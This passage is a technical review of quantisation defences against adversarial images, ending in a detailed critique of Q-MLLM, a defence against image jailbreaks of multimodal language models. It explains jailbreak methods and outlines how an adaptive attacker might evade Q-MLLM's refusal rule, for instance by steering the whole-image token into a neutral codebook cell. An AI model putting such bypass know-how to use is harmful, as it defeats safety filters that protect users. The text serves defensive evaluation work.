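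On handwritten digits, a one-step attack with a radius of half the colour range left some of these models with accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing. Such accuracy is implausible, because an attacker with that radius can turn every image solid grey. At a radius of 0.2, a 40-step attack appeared to leave some robustness, but repeating it from more random starting points reduced accuracy to zero.

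Their CIFAR-10 results show that a short attack can overstate robustness. After 20 steps of PGD, some undefended networks scored above the 45.8% that others had reported for an adversarially trained network. A stronger combination of attacks, with 100 or 200 steps and several restarts, reduced every undefended network to zero, while the best bottleneck model kept 15.8%.

### Rounding patches of pixels

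Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, round groups of neighbouring pixels together. They started from randomised discretisation, an earlier defence that adds noise to an image and then replaces each pixel's colour with one from a short list. Their simpler method, pRD, works in four steps:

1. Cut the image into patches that don't overlap. A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image gives 256 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, each described by 12 numbers.
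2. Add random noise to the patches and group them into k clusters. The k cluster centres become the codebook.
3. Add fresh noise to each original patch and replace the patch with the nearest centre.
4. Give the rebuilt image to an ordinary classifier.

The other method, swRD, slides the patch window across the image one pixel at a time. With 4 × 4 patches, most pixels belong to 16 overlapping patches. swRD quantises each patch, then sets each pixel to a weighted average of its values in the quantised patches, giving more weight to patches that changed less when quantised.

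Unlike tokenizers, these methods have no learned encoder that could magnify the perturbation before quantisation. They also build a new codebook from each image, so an attacker can influence both the patches and the entries that replace them. Dong and Mao argue that clusters of whole patches reflect more of the image's structure than clusters of single colours, so a perturbation moves the centres of the patch clusters less.

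The defences sit in front of a classifier with 89.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table includes two adversarially trained classifiers of the same architecture for comparison. The attack is 20-step PGD.

| Defence | Clean (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 85.5 | 65.3 | 58.7 | 22.1 |
| MART, another form of adversarial training | 83.1 | 65.4 | 57.6 | 32.2 |
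| Single pixels, 25 codebook entries | 86.3 | 17.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| pRD, 2 × 2 patches, 20 entries | 73.7 | 61.2 | 53.5 | 37.8 |
| swRD, 4 × 4 patches, 25 entries | 77.6 | 71.2 | 68.0 | 62.0 |

The swRD result would be remarkable if it held up. The classifier was trained without attacked images, yet at 16/255 it is almost twice as accurate as the better of the two adversarially trained networks. Its accuracy falls by only nine points when the radius grows from 4/255 to 16/255, and this weak dependence on radius is itself a reason to suspect gradient masking.

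Dong and Mao do not say whether the attack averaged over the random noise. They also do not say how it computed gradients through the clustering and the nearest-centre rule, so it is unclear whether the attacker was allowed to approximate the quantiser. In tests by Korshunova and colleagues, a similarly short PGD attack made undefended networks look robust. The closest precedent is image quilting, which also replaces patches and makes random choices, and it failed against BPDA combined with averaging. BPDA with averaging, run with more steps and restarts, would be the natural test of pRD and swRD.

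The two methods also come with a theoretical guarantee. The defence classifies t randomly quantised copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. With m classes, this answer is correct with probability at least 1 − m·exp(−2tδ²), provided that δ is not negative and the classifier gets the quantised clean image right. Here

δ = ½ · margin² − D_KL

The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable incorrect class. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attack changes the distribution of quantised images. If the margin is 0.8 and the divergence is 0.2, δ is 0.12. In that case, with 500 copies and ten classes, the probability of a correct answer is above 99.999%.

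Certifying an image this way requires an upper limit on the divergence for every perturbation within the radius. Dong and Mao instead estimated the divergence for particular adversarial images, and they acknowledge that the estimates depend heavily on a setting of the statistical model they fitted. The estimates suggest that patches are more stable than single pixels under large perturbations, but they don't guarantee that no attack will succeed.

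Researchers have also proposed quantisation as a defence in reinforcement learning and radio-signal classification, and Q-MLLM applies it to a language model that receives images through CLIP.

### Discrete tokens and natural changes

Robustness to attacks is separate from robustness to natural shifts, in which images such as sketches, paintings or foggy photographs differ from the training images but were not designed to make the classifier fail. The evidence that discrete tokens help is much better for natural shifts than for attacks.

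In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) added discrete tokens to the input of a vision transformer. An ordinary vision transformer uses a linear layer to turn each patch of pixels into a vector. Their version also runs the image through the encoder of a VQ-GAN, a tokenizer that is trained to reconstruct images and has a codebook of 1,024 entries. For each patch, it joins the 256 numbers of the chosen codebook entry to a pixel vector of only 32 numbers. Another version uses the codebook entry alone.

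The tokenizer keeps an object's shape but often loses its fine texture, so the transformer has to rely more on how the patches fit together. The table shows results for the same transformer trained on ImageNet with and without tokens. Stylized-ImageNet consists of photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, which removes their texture. The last column is an error score (lower is better) over 15 kinds of corruption, including blur and fog.

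| Input | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 78.7 | 28.6 | 10.4 | 53.5 |
| Tokens and pixels | 79.5 | 34.6 | 19.4 | 46.2 |
| Tokens only | 78.7 | 39.1 | 22.2 | 55.2 |

Tokens alone work best on sketches and repainted images, but they slightly worsen the corruption score and lower accuracy on a set of difficult natural photographs from 16.9% to 14.8%. The tokenizer often loses small objects and text, which the pixel vectors help preserve.

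Two further experiments support the explanation. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, the pixel-only transformer classifies by shape in 42% of the cases where it names either object. The figure is 62% with tokens and 96% for people. When Mao, Jiang and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous features from a network with the same architecture as the tokenizer's encoder, the gains disappeared, which suggests that the rounding itself contributes to the improvement.

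None of their experiments used an optimised attack, although they describe discrete tokens as "invariant under small perturbations". That description doesn't hold for attacks on other tokenizers, since a perturbation of 2/255 can change nearly all of TiTok's tokens. An attacker could also use the pixel vectors, which bypass the quantiser.

A later paper on a different method, *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), includes one white-box test of this design. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, the transformer with tokens scored 45.8% and a comparable one without them 44.3%. Even this small lead is uncertain, because Mao, Chen and colleagues don't say whether they approximated the quantiser. The training code of Mao, Jiang and colleagues deliberately stops gradients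 at the tokenizer, so an attacker who used it unchanged would get gradients only through the 32 pixel numbers. A proper test would use straight-through gradients and many steps, the kind of attack that reduced unhardened UniTok's accuracy to zero.

### Using a tokenizer to make training images

Mao, Chen and colleagues proposed discrete adversarial training (DAT), which uses a tokenizer during training and removes it afterwards. They drew on language models, where adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. They suspect this is because altered text resembles errors people make, such as typos, unlike pixel noise, which doesn't resemble anything in real photographs. They therefore used a VQ-GAN to turn perturbations into token changes.

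If Q(x) is the image that the VQ-GAN reconstructs from the tokens of x, each training step computes

δ = α · ∇L(Q(x), y), with the gradient taken at Q(x)

x_adv = Q(x + δ)

and trains the classifier on x_adv. The default α is 0.1, and δ has no fixed radius. The gradient should in principle pass back through the whole VQ-GAN, but this would more than triple the memory and computation. Since the reconstruction closely resembles the original, Mao, Chen and colleagues copy the gradient from one to the other. This is the same identity approximation that Athalye and colleagues used to break defences, here used to generate training data.

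On average, the perturbation changes only 3.8% of the tokens. The appendix to *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* separates the effect of choosing those tokens adversarially from the effect of simply training on reconstructed images. The figures are for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

| Training images | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | Corruption error | Under FGSM (%) |
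|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 12.2 |
| Reconstructed, tokens unchanged | 76.4 | 24.6 | 76.3 | 23.9 |
| Reconstructed, 3.8% of tokens replaced at random | 76.5 | 26.2 | 74.7 | 29.0 |
| DAT | 76.5 | 27.3 | 74.2 | 30.7 |
| Pixel adversarial training at 4/255 | 63.9 | 20.9 | 85.1 | – |

DAT improves every score, but most of its gain under FGSM comes from training on plain reconstructions, which accounts for almost 12 of the 18.5 points. Replacing tokens at random adds another five, and choosing the tokens adversarially adds less than two. Adversarial choice matters more for sketches, where it provides about a third of the gain.

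Conventional adversarial training at 4/255 makes the network worse on clean images, sketches and corruptions. But it is meant to resist attacks at that radius, and the comparison doesn't include any such attacks. The results therefore show that DAT is better for natural shifts, but they don't show that it can replace adversarial training as a defence.

The trained classifier takes ordinary pixels, so an attacker can compute exact gradients without approximating a quantiser. This makes the attack results easier to trust than those for pRD and swRD. Mao, Chen and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images and found that DAT improved robust accuracy. However, they used radii of only 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, the largest of which is half the smallest radius in the main tests of FuseLIP and UniTok. DAT has therefore shown some robustness to very small optimised perturbations and a clearer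 benefit on natural shifts.

They also tried keeping the VQ-GAN in front of the classifier at test time. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 55.4% under FGSM, but fell from 76.5% to 74.8% on clean images and from 27.3% to 25.6% on sketches. The attack took only one step, and they don't explain in the appendix how they computed its gradient through the VQ-GAN, so much of the apparent gain under attack could come from gradient masking.

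## Q-MLLM: a quantiser added to a language model that sees through CLIP

The attacks on TiTok, UniTok and MedITok suggest that a quantiser alone offers little protection, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Q-MLLM*. They put a quantiser between the CLIP encoder and the language model in a LLaVA-type model, and report that gradient-based attacks on the image then failed almost every time. These attacks were jailbreaks, which try to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

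Words reach the language model as discrete tokens, while CLIP's image features are continuous, so an attacker can tune an image with gradients. The Q-MLLM paper argues that making image features discrete would close this route. But discrete tokens don't fully protect text, since an appendix to the same paper cites gradient-based methods that find jailbreaks in text prompts.

### Where the quantiser sits

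Q-MLLM's CLIP encoder divides a 336 × 336 image into 576 patches and outputs 1,024 numbers for each, plus a class token for the whole image. As in LLaVA, a projection turns each patch's features into an input vector for the language model. Q-MLLM then replaces each projected vector with the nearest of 16,000 learned vectors. The 576 choices for an image take about 8,000 bits to store, compared with 1,664 for TiTok and 24,576 for UniTok.

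LLaVA discards the class token, but Q-MLLM projects it too and rounds it to one of 128 entries in a second codebook. The language model never receives this whole-image entry. Q-MLLM uses it only to decide whether to refuse the image.

Q-MLLM has no detokenizer, and its CLIP encoder stays frozen during training. A given perturbation therefore shifts the encoder's features exactly as far as it would without the quantiser, so any protection has to come after the encoder.

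### Training the codebooks, then freezing them

The first training stage uses 558,000 captioned images from LLaVA's training data. It updates the projection and both codebooks, while the language model stays frozen. The loss is

L = L_gen + 0.5 (L_patch + L_image) + 0.1 L_sem

L_gen is the usual caption-prediction loss. L_patch and L_image are the usual quantisation losses for the two codebooks, with a weight of 0.25 on the commitment term. L_sem is the squared distance between the whole-image entry and the language model's final-layer representation of the caption, so it encourages the 128 entries to reflect what an image shows.

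The projection comes before the quantiser, so L_gen can train it only if a gradient passes back through the rounding step. Zhao and colleagues approximate that gradient, and an attacker could do the same.

The second stage freezes the projection and codebooks and trains the language model on 665,000 conversations about images, so that it learns to work with the rounded vectors. Freezing the quantiser is meant to preserve whatever protection it provides. Neither stage uses attacked images, which keeps the added computation low. The first stage took 15.5 GPU hours, compared with 14.8 for LLaVA-1.5, and answering a question took about 5% longer.

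### Refusing an image by its whole-image entry

To set up the refusal rule, Zhao and colleagues ran 50 images from each of seven harmful categories and 500 harmless images through the model, and recorded which whole-image entry each one received. An entry counts as harmful if more than 60% of its images come from one harmful category, and Q-MLLM refuses every later image that receives such an entry. For example, an entry that received ten images would count as harmful if eight of them showed knives, but as neutral if only five did.

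They tested the rule on about 16,000 other images, asking the model to describe each one. The defence success rate is the share of images for which the model gave no harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o. Even a description of an alcoholic drink counts as harmful. The table also includes SafeCLIP, an earlier defence by the same researchers that classifies images with CLIP's original class token.

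| Type of image | Q-MLLM's rule calls it neutral (%) | Defence success, Q-MLLM-7B (%) | Defence success, SafeCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 7.6 | 92.3 | 87.2 |
| Bloody scenes | 34.7 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| Insulting gestures | 37.1 | 62.9 | 62.3 |
| Alcohol | 23.8 | 76.2 | 55.5 |
| Cigarettes | 29.1 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Guns | 19.0 | 81.0 | 65.5 |
| Knives | 16.9 | 83.1 | 65.2 |
| Average | 24.0 | 75.9 | 66.8 |

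LLaVA-1.5 averages 1.0%, so the rule makes a large difference. The rule also refuses 3.6% of harmless images. Using different calibration images, or a threshold of 40% or 80% instead of 60%, hardly changes the results.

In every row, Q-MLLM's first two figures add up to within 0.1 points of 100%, so the language model refused almost none of the harmful images that the rule let through. An attacker who can move the class token into a neutral cell would face almost no further defence.

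Zhao and colleagues did not test such an attack. It would not need a gradient through the quantiser, because the attacker can measure the distance to a cell before the rounding. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, an attack at 4/255 moved the original CLIP's class token a long way. Most harmful categories fall mainly into one or two cells each, which probably leaves many neutral ones to aim for.

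The 75.9% comes from unaltered images, so it measures how well the rule classifies, not how well it resists attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement over SafeCLIP to the extra training on captions. A continuous classifier with the same training might do equally well.

### Results against jailbreaks

Two of the four jailbreak methods, ImgJP and VAA, use gradients to optimise the image. The other two put visible harmful content in the image, as written text or a generated illustration. The table compares Q-MLLM with undefended LLaVA-1.5 and two other defences, CAT and ETA. CAT trains the language model adversarially, and ETA checks the image and the response for harmful content. All figures are defence success rates in per cent.

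| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | CAT | ETA | Q-MLLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, 8/255 | 58.5 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 100 |
| ImgJP, 16/255 | 54.4 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 100 |
| ImgJP, no limit | 26.2 | 83.1 | 94.6 | 100 |
| VAA, no limit | 50.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Text in the image | 43.0 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Generated illustration | 64.8 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 96.5 |
| Average | 49.5 | 84.7 | 92.1 | 98.4 |

The ImgJP test used 520 harmful requests and the VAA test used 40, so the 97.5% score on VAA means that one request succeeded. Q-MLLM also complied with that request when it came without an image, so the attacked image did not cause the failure. Zhao and colleagues then edited the language model to refuse that request, which raised the score to 100%. The new score is not independent evidence because the edit targeted the only request that had succeeded.

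Without images, Q-MLLM refused every request from the two tests with openly harmful content. With images, it failed to refuse about 3.5% of them. The quantiser evidently lets some harmful content through, as noted in the appendix.

The paper doesn't separate the contributions of the two codebooks. Some jailbreak images, such as an illustration of a weapon, may trigger the refusal rule before the language model receives them. A heavily perturbed image could also be assigned to a harmful cell by accident. Running the jailbreak tests with the rule switched off would show how much the 16,000 patch entries contribute.

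The baselines also do not include a CLIP encoder hardened with FARE, which is the most direct competitor against small perturbations. CAT and ETA leave the image encoder unchanged.

### Is the language model doing the refusing?

LLaVA-1.5 and Q-MLLM-7B appear to use different language models. LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna-7B. The paper says Q-MLLM-7B is based on "Llama2-7B", but cites the source for Vicuna. If Q-MLLM-7B uses the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, it might resist more jailbreaks than LLaVA-1.5 even without a quantiser.

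Refusal rates without images would help to settle this, but the appendix gives them only for Q-MLLM-7B, not for LLaVA-1.5, and omits the ImgJP requests. The gap between 49.5% and 98.4% therefore can't be attributed to the quantiser alone.

Two other models provide better comparisons. One is the undefended LLaVA-Next-8B, which, like Q-MLLM-8B, uses a version of Llama-3-8B. Against ImgJP without a limit, Q-MLLM-8B scores 100% and LLaVA-Next-8B scores 53.8%. The other is InstructBLIP, a multimodal model that connects its image encoder to its language model differently. When Zhao and colleagues added their quantiser to InstructBLIP, its score on the same test rose from 33.2% to 100%.

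These pairs aren't perfectly matched, because LLaVA-Next-8B has a different architecture and training data, and the paper gives little detail about how the quantised InstructBLIP was trained. But the same jump appears in three models, so a change of language model is unlikely to explain the whole jump. Adding the quantiser and retraining the model with it seems to make these particular attacks fail.

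### The cost on ordinary tasks

The next table gives results on unattacked images. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, and its three versions differ in how they choose the absent objects. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model identifies. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, and MM-Vet has open-ended questions about images. The last row shows a version of Q-MLLM that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the training data for LLaVA-Next.

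| Model | POPE (F1) | ScienceQA (%) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.1 / 83.6 / 82.3 | 61.2 | 29.2 |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 78.2 / 79.9 / 78.5 | 66.2 | 27.9 |
| Q-MLLM-7B, further data | 85.9 / 83.5 / 82.4 | 69.9 | 29.8 |

Zhao and colleagues call the loss negligible, at less than 5% in relative terms. On POPE it is slightly more, 5.4% on average and 7% on the first version. The gain on ScienceQA is more plausibly due to a different language model. Rounding is an unlikely cause because it can only remove information about the image.

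The extra data brings the POPE score back to LLaVA-1.5's level. However, LLaVA-1.5 did not receive the same data, so some of the loss in performance from rounding may remain. The paper gives no jailbreak results for this improved version.

InstructBLIP is a closer comparison. Its average POPE score fell from 72.2 to 71.8 after quantisation, and its ScienceQA score changed by at most 0.1 points. Quantisation may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, at least in a model that was less accurate on POPE to begin with.

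### Does the quantiser stop the gradient?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failed attacks mainly to a "stop-gradient operation" in the quantiser, which they say blocks the path from the language model's output back to the pixels. They support this with plots of the attacker's loss over 2,000 steps, for a single harmful request with no limit on the perturbation. A lower loss means the model is closer to giving the response the attacker wants.

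With a step size of 1/255, the loss on LLaVA-1.5 falls below 50 after about 500 steps, while the loss on Q-MLLM falls for about 250 steps and then stays flat. With a step size of 4/255, the loss on Q-MLLM makes larger jumps and settles after about 500 steps. With a smaller step size, it hardly changes (the text gives this size as 0.5/255, but the figure's caption gives 0.25/255).

These curves don't fit a fully blocked gradient. If every pixel had a gradient of zero, the attack would never change the image, and the loss would stay at its starting value for all step sizes. The loss fell for 250 steps, which suggests that the attack received at least some useful information.

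The published model code supports the same conclusion. Both quantisers use the straight-through estimator in *qllava-1.5 / qllava_final.py*, which vincentchao published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The code applies a stop-gradient operation only to the difference between the codebook entry and the embedding, so it doesn't block the gradient. The file appears to come from the Q-MLLM team, since the project's model card links to a model under the same account.

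It isn't known whether the attacks in the paper ran on this code. If they did, the attacker already had straight-through gradients, and the results are stronger evidence than the paper's explanation implies, because the attack failed despite having a usable approximation of the gradient. Even then, it may have failed only because its step size was fixed. If the attacks ran on a version that cut the gradient completely, the 100% result could be due entirely to gradient masking, like the early results for thermometer encoding that Athalye and colleagues overturned.

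### Small steps can still cross a boundary

The second part of the explanation is that the attacker stays trapped because small steps never take an embedding into a new cell. But the steps add up. At 0.5/255 each, 2,000 steps in the same direction would cover almost four times the full range of colour values.

The steps would also tend to keep their direction, because with the straight-through estimator the gradient at the quantiser's output stays the same until an entry changes. The embeddings would therefore tend to drift steadily towards a boundary. If they don't, a more likely reason is that the approximated gradient points in unhelpful or conflicting directions. That would be a weakness of this search that another search might not share.

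Zhao and colleagues report that larger steps sometimes cross boundaries and that the loss then falls in "discrete jumps", which they consider too coarse to be effective. But they show curves for only three step sizes and report no random restarts or automatic step-size control, which APGD provides. They also don't report how many of the 576 patch entries change under attack, so there is no direct evidence that the perturbations stay within their cells.

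Their third point is more plausible: rounding error acts like noise and drowns out the attacker's signal. Q-MLLM uses a single entry for a whole vector of 4,096 numbers, while UniTok rounds only eight numbers at a time. Q-MLLM's rounding is therefore probably much coarser, and its straight-through gradients may be less accurate under the error bound of Huh and colleagues.

This could make Q-MLLM harder to attack than UniTok with the same method, but it would not mean that harmful images are rarer. A smoother approximation of the quantiser, or a search without gradients, might still find them.

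The scores show two of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list: an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails, and increasing the radius does no additional damage. These signs are less conclusive for jailbreaks than for classification. An unlimited attacker can always make a classifier fail by replacing the picture with one from another class, but there may be no picture that makes a given language model comply. A model that would refuse whatever the image showed would be expected to score 100% at every radius.

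### Searches without gradients

Zhao and colleagues say they can't guarantee robustness against gradient-free attacks, such as the random search in AutoAttack. They expect these attacks to struggle because jailbreaking is a complicated objective, the models are large, and the attacker has only 16,000 patch entries to work with.

The model's size is a weak argument here because, although it makes each query slower, a random search needs no gradients through the model's billions of parameters. The 16,000 entries are not much of a restriction either, since the image fills 576 positions and each can take any entry that the encoder can reach. Text prompts also consist of entries from a finite vocabulary, and the paper's appendix cites random search among the methods that find text jailbreaks.

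The complexity of the objective is a better argument. A classifier's score usually changes a little with each successful step, but a language model may keep refusing until the image is almost exactly right. A random search could then need too many queries to be practical, though only an experiment can show whether it does.

### An attacker who adapts

The paper and its six appendices report no adaptive test, in which the attacker knows about the quantiser and designs the attack around it. The threat model gives the attacker full access to the model's weights and gradients, but Zhao and colleagues used that access to run existing attacks, apparently without changing them for the quantiser.

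Other researchers have published such tests for defences of this kind. *MMAligner* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal representations to make it refuse harmful requests, and tests it with an image attack that directly targets this mechanism. The attack produced coherent harmful answers in at most 5% of cases, but it ran for only ten steps, so the test is not demanding. *MMAligner* also counts incoherent responses separately from refusals. Q-MLLM's defence success rate doesn't make this distinction, so a nonsensical answer to a harmful request counts as a successful defence, even if the attack has made the model useless.

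Results on tokenizers give good reason to expect that an adaptive attacker would do better. UniTok lost all its ImageNet accuracy when Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it with straight-through gradients, and in their published examples UniTok-MLLM wrote the attacker's sentences despite its quantiser. The 2024 study of Chameleon had already found that non-differentiable tokenization did not prevent gradient-based image attacks. That earlier finding also qualifies Bhagwatkar and colleagues' claim to be the first to study the robustness of discrete image tokenizers.

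These results contradict the general claim that gradient-based attacks and discrete features are fundamentally incompatible. They don't prove that Q-MLLM would fail, because its quantiser is coarser than UniTok's, and making a model write a chosen sentence can be easier than making it comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

The next version of Q-MLLM may make a direct comparison possible. A copy of the *Q-MLLM* model card from Hugging Face lists a "v2.0" built on UniTok, with defence success rates of 98.4% against jailbreaks and 78.4% on harmful images. The card doesn't describe the attacks used to measure these rates. If the new version uses UniTok's original encoder, a published attack can already change its tokens.

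Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on ScienceQA, POPE and MM-Vet only with clean images, so their results don't show whether Q-MLLM resists attacks that aim for wrong answers instead of harmful ones. Rounding can't block the gradient of an embedding attack, and Q-MLLM's CLIP encoder has had no adversarial training. Such an attack might well make the model misdescribe a picture, even if no image can make it comply with a harmful request.

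As of October 2026, there seem to be no independent re-evaluations of Q-MLLM. Its results show that it resists the attacks its designers ran, but not yet that it resists an attacker who adapts to the quantiser. A convincing test would confirm that gradients reach the pixels, try several gradient approximations with many steps and restarts, and add a gradient-free search. It would also need a control model with the same language model and training but no rounding, to show whether discreteness caused any robustness.
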